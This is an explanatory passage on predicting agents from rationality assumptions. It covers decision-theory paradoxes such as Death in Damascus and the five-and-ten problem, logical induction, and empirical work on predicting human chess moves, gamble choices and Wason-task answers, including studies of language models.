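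When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, extra assumptions can let a predictor tell whether he made a mistake or did it on purpose. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions in 2019 with simulated agents. The first was that the predictor already knows what the agent wants in some tasks. For example, if we know that the boy is saving for a toy and see him miscount his own money, we learn how he subtracts and can apply this to his lemonade stand. The second was that the agent is close to perfectly rational, so its mistakes are small departures from what it wants. A predictor can also assume, as Dennett does, that people usually report their desires truthfully. If the boy apologizes, his apology is then evidence that he wanted to give the right change.

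The two assumptions that Dennett extended to the creatures on the distant planet can also help a predictor decide what to revise. If an agent reasons perfectly, the predictor knows its planner and can infer what it wants from its behaviour. Knowing that an agent wants to survive gives the predictor part of the reward function, which makes it possible to find mistakes in the agent's behaviour. Someone who steps off the kerb in front of a bus, for instance, has probably not seen it. When both assumptions are only defaults, an act that looks self-destructive might be either a mistake or what the agent wanted. The travellers could not ask the creature which it was until they had learned its language, and to translate its answer they would need some idea of what it believed and wanted.

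## Predicting agents that can reason about the prediction

Once the travellers have learned the creatures' language, a creature could ask them what they expect it to do next. If they answer, the creature can reason about the forecast and may act differently because of it. So far, the problem with the logic assumption has been that no finite agent can satisfy it, but in some situations that involve prediction, even an agent with unlimited time and memory couldn't.

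### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose a creature is about to take either the left or the right path, and all it wants is to prove the travellers wrong. Consider four assumptions:

1. The travellers announce "left" or "right" before the creature moves.
2. The creature draws the consequences of what it hears.
3. It does what it prefers, which is to take the path they didn't name.
4. The forecast is correct.

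If the travellers announce "left", the creature works out that going right will prove them wrong, and goes right. If they announce "right", it goes left. Either way the forecast is false, so the four assumptions can't all hold. Knowing more about the creature wouldn't help, because even if the travellers knew exactly how it would respond to each announcement, either one would still be false.

The easiest assumption to give up is that the prediction is announced. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, concludes that a predictor facing such an agent either isn't accurate or doesn't share the prediction. If the travellers seal their forecast in an envelope instead of announcing it, they can be right every time.

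But this works only if the creature can't deduce what is in the envelope. Suppose the travellers make their forecasts with a computer program, and the creature knows the program and all its data. The program's output follows from what the creature knows, so a logically omniscient creature also knows the forecast. If it defies every forecast it knows, the forecasts can't be accurate. They can still be accurate if the creature's reasoning is bounded. For example, if the program takes an hour to run and the creature needs a week to do the same calculation, the travellers can seal a correct forecast before the creature knows what to defy.

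A creature that does whatever it hears predicted has the opposite weakness. If it goes left when it hears "left" and right when it hears "right", either prediction would come true, so whoever announces the prediction controls what the creature does.

Announcing a probability helps only a little. The contrary creature goes right whenever the travellers put the chance of left above 50%, and left whenever they put it below 50%. Only a forecast of 50% could be correct, and only if the creature then tosses a coin. Large groups of people tend to respond more gradually, and the economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can still come true when they do. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and would lose half a point for every point the forecast rises above 50%. A forecast of 56⅔% then lowers the candidate's vote by 3⅓ points,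 to exactly 56⅔%.

### An agent that can deduce its own choice

The contradiction can arise without an outside predictor. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an artificial agent chooses between two options. Option *a₀* pays ½. Option *a₁* pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses *a₀* in this situation, and 0 otherwise.

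Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, knows its own program and always takes the option it believes to be worth more. Since its choice follows from its program, it knows what it will choose. If it knows that it will choose *a₀*, then it knows that *a₁* is worth 1, so it chooses *a₁*. If it knows that it will choose *a₁*, then it knows that *a₁* is worth 0, so it chooses *a₀*. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

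Logical omniscience is consistent by itself, as Hintikka's possible-worlds model shows. It leads to a contradiction when the agent also knows how it works and always acts on its beliefs. A predictor who strictly assumes that agents obey logic must therefore say that such an agent either doesn't know its own program or sometimes fails to choose what it believes to be best. The agent also avoids the contradiction if it can toss a coin whose result the offer doesn't depend on. Yet the problem looks easy, since anyone who takes *a₁* gets nothing and the sensible choice is *a₀*, which gives ½.

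### Death in Damascus

The servant who fled to Samarra to escape Death was easy to predict, because he wanted to live and didn't know that Death expected to meet him there.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) describes a man who can reason about a prediction of where he will be. He meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago on the basis of highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in. He must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

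Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add some numbers. The man values his life at $1,000, and going to Aleppo costs $1. They make Death a perfect predictor, but suppose instead that Death is right 99% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If the man thinks that he will go to Aleppo with probability *q*, he should think that the book names Aleppo with probability

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

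The book is already written, so nothing he does now can change it. He lives if he stays and the book names Aleppo, or if he goes and it names Damascus. Staying is therefore worth 10 + 980q dollars, and going is worth 989 − 980q dollars.

| Probability he gives to going | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $989 |
| 0.1 | $108 | $891 |
| 0.4995 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.9 | $892 | $107 |
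| 1 | $990 | $9 |

As soon as the man decides which city to be in, he has reason to choose the other. He reasons perfectly and wants only to live, as the two assumptions require, but a predictor looking for the rational act finds no stable answer. Death is still right 99 times in 100, so Death must know something besides the man's beliefs and desires, such as how he decides when his reasons keep reversing. That kind of knowledge belongs to the design stance.

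### What the man should do

The values in the table come from causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. Its defenders reply that the man hasn't finished deliberating. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that he should choose using everything he believes at the time, including what he has just learned about his own leanings. If he shifts gradually towards whichever city looks better, under plausible assumptions he ends up where the two look equally good, which with these figures is at *q* ≈ 0.4995. Causal theorists disagree about what he may do then. James Joyce holds that he may go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that the theory determines only what he should believe.

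This result is odd, because the calculation now gives the man about an even chance of survival in either city, though he knows that 99 out of 100 people in his position die. Schwarz raises a further difficulty with a case in which Death is right only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will strike the man down if he ends up unsure what to do. It seems better for him to settle on one city and take a 40% chance of living, even though the other city will look better once he has chosen.

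Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good a sign it is. Either choice is a sign that Death will be waiting, so staying is worth 1% of $1,000, or $10, and going is worth $9. The man stays, and this decision is stable. But Soares and Levinstein think the theory goes wrong in other cases. In one, an honest and accurate predictor writes to tell a homeowner that exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and the homeowner won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because it would be an excellent sign, even though paying wouldn't remove any termites.

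Soares and Levinstein defend functional decision theory, in which agents ask what would happen if their decision procedure had a different output. Death's prediction depends on that procedure too, so if the man went to Aleppo, Death would be there, and so he stays and saves the dollar. The homeowner doesn't pay, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on the decision procedure. However, the theory requires agents to reason about what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that nobody yet has a full theory of this.

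The man could also toss a coin. If Death can't foresee how it lands, the man lives half the time. Armendt mentions the objection that Death might catch anyone who tries this, and warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. In a case from Arif Ahmed, the coin is already one of the options. Going to Aleppo is now free, but tossing an unpredictable coin costs $1. The toss is worth $499, which is $500 for the even chance of survival minus the $1 charge. By the causal calculation, the values of the two cities always add up to $1,000, so one of them is always worth at least $500 and the coin never looks best. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that anyone would refuse the coin. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz answers that the argument ignores how deliberation changes the man's beliefs, since he can't settle on either city. But in the only stable state Schwarz finds, the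 man is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

For a predictor, these theories are rival accounts of what "rational" means. If the man follows evidential or functional decision theory, he will stay in Damascus, but if he follows causal decision theory, the forecast is close to even between staying and leaving. A predictor who assumes only that he is rational and wants to live can't tell which theory he follows.

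The warning also raises the problem of the contrary creature again. *Death in Damascus* points out that Death can't warn everyone who is about to die. If someone will die if they stay in Damascus, but would flee safely to Aleppo if warned, then any warning to them would be false.

### The five and ten problem

An agent that knows what it will do may also be unable to calculate what its other options are worth. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that wants only money and must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of any result given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined. The mouse's predictor couldn't make a forecast for the same reason.

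An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose it knows its own program and the rules of the situation. It looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to take the ten. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five:

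1. Let S be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". Suppose S is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true too, because in classical logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can check this reasoning, which means that the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true" is itself provable.
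5. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever a sentence of that kind is provable, so is S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical error. It takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the five. Searching for the shortest proofs first works in this simple case but fails when the situation is harder to predict, because the misleading proof may then be shorter.

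A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. In one example, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path, except that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it right. It reasons that if it went right, it would be insane and many bad things would follow, so it keeps going left. Like Selten's trembling hand, the cosmic ray gives going right some probability, but the agent can infer from it only what would happen if it went right because of a malfunction.

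Demski and Garrabrant discuss having the agent take each option now and then, at moments it can't foresee, so that it learns from experience. This often works, but an act done as a policy may have different results from the same act done occasionally at random. A guard who steals once on a random impulse may get away with it, but an employer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard who steals as a policy.

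The same logic applies to a predictor who takes "these creatures never destroy themselves" as an axiom. The travellers can prove from it that if a creature walks into their campfire, it will burn. They can also prove that if it walks in, it will come out unharmed. Both statements are trivially true because the creature never walks in, so the axiom can't help the travellers decide whether to put a fence around the fire. A creature that held the axiom about itself might be in danger. It could prove that walking into the fire would bring it great riches, and if it chose the action with the highest proven payoff, it would walk in. To avoid this, the creature has to work out what fire does to creatures without assuming that it will stay out. People seem to do this easily, as when they see that the five-dollar note is worth less even though they are sure they won't take it.

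### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

In the centipede game, a surprising move left the players unsure what to believe. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that in some games rational players may never learn to predict each other, even if they play forever and see every move.

The example is a game of matching pennies in which two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. B buys A an ice cream cone if both pennies are heads and a milkshake if both are tails. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which player showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

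Suppose B seems to be alternating, so A predicts tails. A then plays tails for certain, hoping to match. But if B is a good predictor too, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must choose at random, and the other must know the approximate probabilities.

But a perfectly rational player randomizes only when the two options are exactly equal in value. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, then B's options are equal only if

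0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake)

where *u* measures how much B likes each result. B's tastes would have to satisfy this equation exactly. If they could be any numbers within some range, the probability of that is zero. After ten rounds there are only finitely many predictions that B could have reached, so it is still zero when all of them are counted. Both players therefore nearly always choose without randomizing, and at least one of them predicts badly.

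This argument covers players who think only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players with any degree of patience and any rule for learning from past moves. It starts with two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every action has a positive probability in every equilibrium. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount that only the player receiving that payoff knows. A player *learns to predict* if the average squared gap between the player's forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict.

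An onlooker can predict the players more easily than they can predict each other. The same paper notes that the players' average behaviour may be quite regular, and in matching pennies one simple learning rule produces long-run frequencies that match the equilibrium. Dennett's predictor is usually an onlooker, like the travellers watching from a distance, and the theorem applies only to predictors who join the game. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. A player who followed the exponential choice rule would randomize even when one option was slightly better. Two such players could settle into steady frequencies and learn them, so a small departure from rationality can make it easier for agents to predict each other.

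Players can also learn to predict each other if each one's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other uses. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved this in 1993 and called the condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to satisfy because each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the other's, and may be one that the other never considered possible. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a large class of strategies that satisfies it. The class includes every strategy that a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class.

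They do this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would make itself false, as with the contrary creature, the oracle answers at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which uses the same device, explains why Foster and Young's argument fails here. The oracle helps determine the players' beliefs, so it can make two options exactly equal in value. No computer can be such an oracle, but a program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the oracle's. Nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are.

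### Logical induction

Some researchers have tried to define good reasoning for agents that, like humans, aren't logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them.

A reasoner's probabilities can be treated as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a separate process slowly proves more theorems. A trader is a program that reads the prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its possible gains and losses are those consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if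 no efficient (polynomial-time) trader can exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this condition, and that much else follows from it. The reasoner's prices converge, approaching $1 for provable statements and $0 for refutable ones. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give each one a high price by the day it appears on the list, even when its proof would take far longer to find. For digits of pi too far out to compute, it learns to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%, if no efficient method can do better.

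It can also handle the contrary creature. Suppose that each day the creature takes the left path if and only if the market's probability that it will do so is below 50%. A price well below 50 cents would be too low, because the creature would go left, and a price well above 50 cents would be too high, because the creature would go right. Traders who noticed this would profit, so the prices must converge to 50 cents. These prices still don't predict which way the creature will go on any given day, but no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from that.

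These guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. A predictor who knew that Joe was a logical inductor could forecast that his price for "thirteen dozen eggs make 156" would approach $1, but not that it would be close to $1 by the time he went shopping. The program in the proof is also far too slow to use.

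### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction concerns belief. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an agent can't simply choose whatever has the highest expected value according to a logical inductor's probabilities, because it still wouldn't know how to judge options it doesn't take. They therefore define rational choice without reference to what other options would have yielded.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

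- Its estimates are not, on average and in the long run, higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it by following its advice, and finds that its rewards fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate their rewards lose their wealth, but each receives a small allowance so that it can bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this takes only slightly longer to compute than the hypotheses, and that no such agent can be as fast as all the hypotheses it considers.

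They also prove that if one option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently recognize this, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, *a₀* guarantees ½, so the agent comes to choose it almost every time. Similarly, if the agent can either take a sure 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of pi for a reward of 1 or 0, it learns to take the 0.6, though not necessarily the first time.

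The agent avoids the foolish choice, *a₁*, almost every time, but not every time. One hypothesis recommends *a₁* and promises a reward of 1. Because that is always more than ½, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis. It therefore takes *a₁* and gets nothing infinitely often, although the share of its choices that are *a₁* shrinks to zero. A prediction that the agent never takes *a₁* is therefore wrong, even in the long run.

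When two of these agents play each other, the theory predicts much less. Each will eventually average at least as much as it could guarantee itself by sticking to one action. But for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of these agents settles arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, some pairs learn to cooperate even though each agent cares only about the current round, so knowing only that both players are rational in this sense isn't enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

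The theory also assumes that the agent will always have another decision to make. Such an agent learns that an option is bad by trying it repeatedly, so it can't reliably learn to avoid cliffs, because the first fall can kill it. To predict that a creature will stay away from the edge, the travellers have to assume that it inherited its caution or that it can work out what a fall would do without trying one.

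## Checking the predictions against what people did

Dennett's chess player predicts that the machine will make the best move. A player can predict the same of a human opponent, and because people have played billions of games online, researchers can count how often that prediction is right. Researchers have similarly checked predictions about how people choose between gambles and answer logic puzzles.

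### Predicting chess moves

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured how often several chess programs chose the same move as a human player. They took games from the website Lichess and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average was 1525). Each group supplied about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

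Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess would match at most about 5% of the time. Assuming that people play the best move therefore predicts their moves far better than guessing, but it is still wrong more than half the time.

An obvious correction is to weaken the program. Dennett's predictor starts with perfect rationality and revises downwards, and the simplest way to do this in chess is to limit how many moves ahead the program searches. The researchers tried 15 limits. For players rated around 1900, selected versions did as follows:

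| Search depth (single moves ahead) | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 35.4% |
| 9 | 39.8% |
| 11 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 41.1% |

The weakened versions also matched strong players better than weak ones, despite playing at a weaker level. For players of almost every rating, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions, even though it played far better than they did. In the simulated traffic that Kim and colleagues studied, however, planners with limited foresight predicted people better. The difference may be that a program searching five moves ahead never overlooks a two-move threat, while a weak human player may follow one line much further and miss the threat.

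McIlroy-Young and colleagues got much better results by training a neural network, Maia, to predict human moves rather than to win. They trained a separate version for each rating group, on 12 million games each. The versions they report in detail reached accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

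Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) combined the versions into a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. Their paper, *Maia-2*, compares it with the older programs:

| Players' rating | Stockfish (depth 15) | Leela (strongest version) | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

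Leela is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. As players improve, they find the best move more often, and Stockfish's disadvantage shrinks from about 15 points to 9. Maia-2 also gives each move a probability. On average, the uncertainty in these probabilities is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely moves, which is close to Dennett's guess that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position are worth considering.

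The current best model, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of chess moves in a test on which Maia-2 predicts 52.0%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Chessformer*, think accuracy at low and intermediate levels has nearly stopped improving, at around 50%. Weaker players have simple ideas but play inconsistently, and even the same person may choose a different move when a position comes up again. Strong players are more consistent but harder to understand, so better models still improve predictions of their moves.

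Maia-3 also uses the earlier positions in a game, which a perfect player would ignore. The best move depends only on the current position and a few facts such as whether castling is still allowed. Showing a small version of the model the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains in predicting weaker players. People carry on with plans, and their earlier moves reveal their weaknesses.

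Knowing the individual helps too, but it can take a lot of data. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining the original Maia on one person's games added 4 to 5 points if there were at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games because it starts from players with similar habits.

Dennett mentioned chess players who say that an opponent will forget about a knight after moving the queen. Anyone who makes that forecast has to notice the knight. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found something similar inside the model Maia-2, using positions in which it predicts a serious mistake when set to a low rating and the best move when set to a high one. From the model's internal state, simple classifiers could tell whether each of 172 features, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present on the board,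 with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the model's last layer raised the share of these positions in which it found the best move at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The experiment shows that a model can predict an oversight while still representing what the player overlooks. It doesn't show that beginners notice the threats they ignore, because it tested the model and not people.

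### Choosing between gambles

Chess players often miss the best move because it is hard to find, but the arithmetic of a simple gamble is much easier. A gamble's *expected value* is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 80%, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 3,200.

In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of respondents turned down this gamble for a certain 3,000. They may have had good reason, since the first 3,000 may matter more to someone than the next 1,000. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing each payoff *x* with its utility to the person, *u*(*x*). But Kahneman and Tversky also offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and now 65% chose the 4,000. Setting *u*(0) at 0, the two popular choices require

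*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000)

0.25 × *u*(3,000) < 0.2 × *u*(4,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives *u*(3,000) < 0.8 × *u*(4,000), which contradicts the first. No utilities can explain both choices, and more than half of the respondents violated the theory in this way. The mistake is systematic because people give extra weight to certainty.

To see how much such patterns matter in general, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, they fitted theories to most of the pairs and tested them on the rest. One measure was how often a theory correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred:

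| Theory | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with utilities learned from the data | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, which also lets people distort probabilities | 82.3% |
| A mixture of simple theories | 84.2% |
| A neural network with no theory | 84.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first row shows expected utility theory, which is more flexible than expected value because it doesn't require utility to equal the payoff. It also uses the exponential choice rule, which allows for random slips, so the theories in the other rows do better by capturing errors that are not random. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other one offers, which expected utility theory does not allow.

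The mixture has a special rule for pairs in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. A rational agent would never choose the worse gamble, but the model gives that choice a small fixed probability, fitted to the data.

A prediction of the majority's choice leaves out how many people chose differently. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict the proportion of people who would choose each option in 60 new problems. The organizers converted each model's error into a number of people. A score of 10 means you would have to watch about 10 people choose before their average predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

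On the simplest problems, a version of prospect theory that allowed no random error scored 0.97, so watching one person was slightly more useful than the theory. A version that allowed random error scored 7.24. The best existing theory in the comparison, called BEAST, scored 15.24. BEAST assumes that people respond to expected values, as a rational agent would, but also imagine a few possible outcomes and try to avoid regret.

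The winning entry in the full competition was a machine-learning program that used BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind them. It scored 23.7. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th out of 20. With Peterson and colleagues' much larger data set, however, a neural network without any theory outperformed BEAST, so a good theory of people's choices is most useful when there are few choices to learn from.

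### What language models expect of people

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B to predict people's choices and also to choose as a person would. They then compared the answers with a large set of real decisions. In both tasks, the models' answers were closer to expected value theory than to what people had done, even though language models train on a great deal of writing about human mistakes.

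People make a similar mistake about one another. They tend to interpret other people's choices as rational. Liu and colleagues compared what models and people inferred from others' choices and found that the inferences were highly correlated. The models seem to have learned how people expect others to act rather than how people do act. This supports Dennett's view that people interpret one another by assuming rationality, but it also shows that the assumption can make their forecasts worse.

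The models in that study are now two years old, and several later studies look at how newer ones make their own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that their decisions generally fit expected utility theory. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like humans in tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) warns against using language models as stand-ins for people, because the two differ systematically in risky choices.

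These results don't settle whether newer models still overestimate how rationally people act, because a model that maximizes its own expected gains could correctly predict that a person won't maximize theirs.

Researchers can also train a language model directly on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did.

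Critics questioned whether Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism behind it, and that the same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system can match people's answers without reaching them the way people do.

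How Centaur reaches its answers matters when the task changes, even to someone who only wants forecasts. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Centaur resembles Sally, the imaginary robot who shares Mary's beliefs but works differently inside, so her errors may not match Mary's.

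### Four cards and a glass of beer

The rule in Wason's four-card puzzle was that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Of the 128 students, 46% chose E and 4, 33% chose E alone, and 4% chose the correct answer, E and 7. Assuming that students obey logic would therefore have predicted their choices correctly 4% of the time, while guessing at random among the 16 possible sets of cards would have been right about 6% of the time.

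The psychologist Jonathan Evans noticed that people tend to choose the cards the rule mentions. If the rule becomes "a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number", E and 4 are the correct cards, and many more people get it right. A predictor who expects people to choose E and 4 will do well in both versions without assuming that anyone has reasoned about the rule.

People also do much better when the rule concerns something familiar. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox had students in Florida imagine being a police officer checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards showed "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years old" and "16 years old". Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

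Experience of bars can't be the whole explanation. In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak gave people an unfamiliar rule about immigration forms and cholera. More of them chose correctly when told that the rule's purpose was to check that passengers had been vaccinated. Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people have practical rules for reasoning about permission, which they can apply to new cases.

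But the two kinds of puzzle may not be the same logical task. The officer in the bar looks for people who break a rule that is in force, while the student with the letters and numbers has to find out whether the rule is true. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argue that the student's task can be interpreted in many more ways. Some students, for example, wonder whether the rule allows exceptions.

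Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater went further in 1994 and argued that the usual wrong answer is a sensible one to a different question. Suppose students treat the four cards as a sample from a large pack and want to learn whether the rule holds for the whole pack. Say that 10% of the cards have a vowel and 20% have an even number, and that a student thinks it equally likely that the rule holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, all the vowels are on cards with even numbers, so half of those cards have a vowel. The student can then work out how much each card would be expected to reduce this uncertainty, measured in bits, where 1 bit would settle the question completely:

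| Card | Chance of the other feature on the back if the rule holds | Chance if there is no connection | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100% even number | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| 4 | 50% vowel | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| 7 | 0% vowel | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| K | 11% even number | 20% | 0.01 bits |

Finding a vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule, but vowels are so rare that the student probably won't find one. The 4 is therefore nearly three times as useful as the 7. The order of the cards in the table also matches how often people choose them.

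This explanation works only if people ignore the instruction that the rule is about the four cards in front of them. Evidence also suggests that many students understand the puzzle as Wason meant it and make a mistake. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, were more likely to choose E and 7. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to students in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If E and 4 were the right answer to the question students had in mind, it would be surprising for discussion to lead so many groups to E and 7.

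Both sides expect the same answers to the original puzzle, but they disagree about what would change those answers. Oaksford and Chater predict that people will choose the 7 more often when vowels are common, and experiments on this have given mixed results. Their theory came nearly 30 years after Wason introduced the puzzle. It is much easier to find a question that makes a known answer rational than to predict beforehand which question people will have in mind.

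### Why seven times five is easy to predict

Dennett made a much safer prediction when he said that more than nine hundred in a thousand mathematicians would correctly multiply seven by five. He offered to bet money on it, and thought that any Martians we could talk to would get it right with as few exceptions. He reasoned that people are designed well enough to get the answer right and to want to do so.

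The sum is also easy for the predictor and has only one right answer. A chess position with a single good move is similar. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that all their models predicted people's moves more accurately as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew. The only good move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece.

Difficulty has to be judged relative to the agent, as it is in Cherniak's theory of feasible inference. The card puzzle is far simpler than chess by any formal measure. Yet predicting perfect play is right about 37% of the time for weaker chess players, while predicting perfect logic was right for only 4% of Johnson-Laird and Wason's students. The beer version has the same arrangement of cards, but people know what a drinking rule is for and what breaking it looks like.

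Whether the rational act is still the best single guess depends on how people's errors are distributed. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among ten inferior ones. Each inferior move then gets 6%, so the best move is the best prediction unless we know more about the players. If more than 40% of all players make the same mistake, it is better to predict that mistake. In the card task, predicting E and 4 instead of E and 7 raises the success rate from 4% to 46%.

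The intentional stance can predict systematic errors if the predictor knows what causes them. Dennett describes training a man to press a button under the longer of two pictures, then showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. The predictor expects him to press the button under the line that *looks* longer. He would be acting sensibly on a false belief, but the predictor has to know that human eyes produce that belief.

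Assuming that an agent is rational can still be useful to a predictor who has no such knowledge. Dennett's example is a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps to a bar and press it for food. If the bar is moved an inch further away, someone who has recorded only the mouse's movements should expect it to stop after four steps and poke its nose into empty air, while someone who thinks it wants the food will expect a fifth step.

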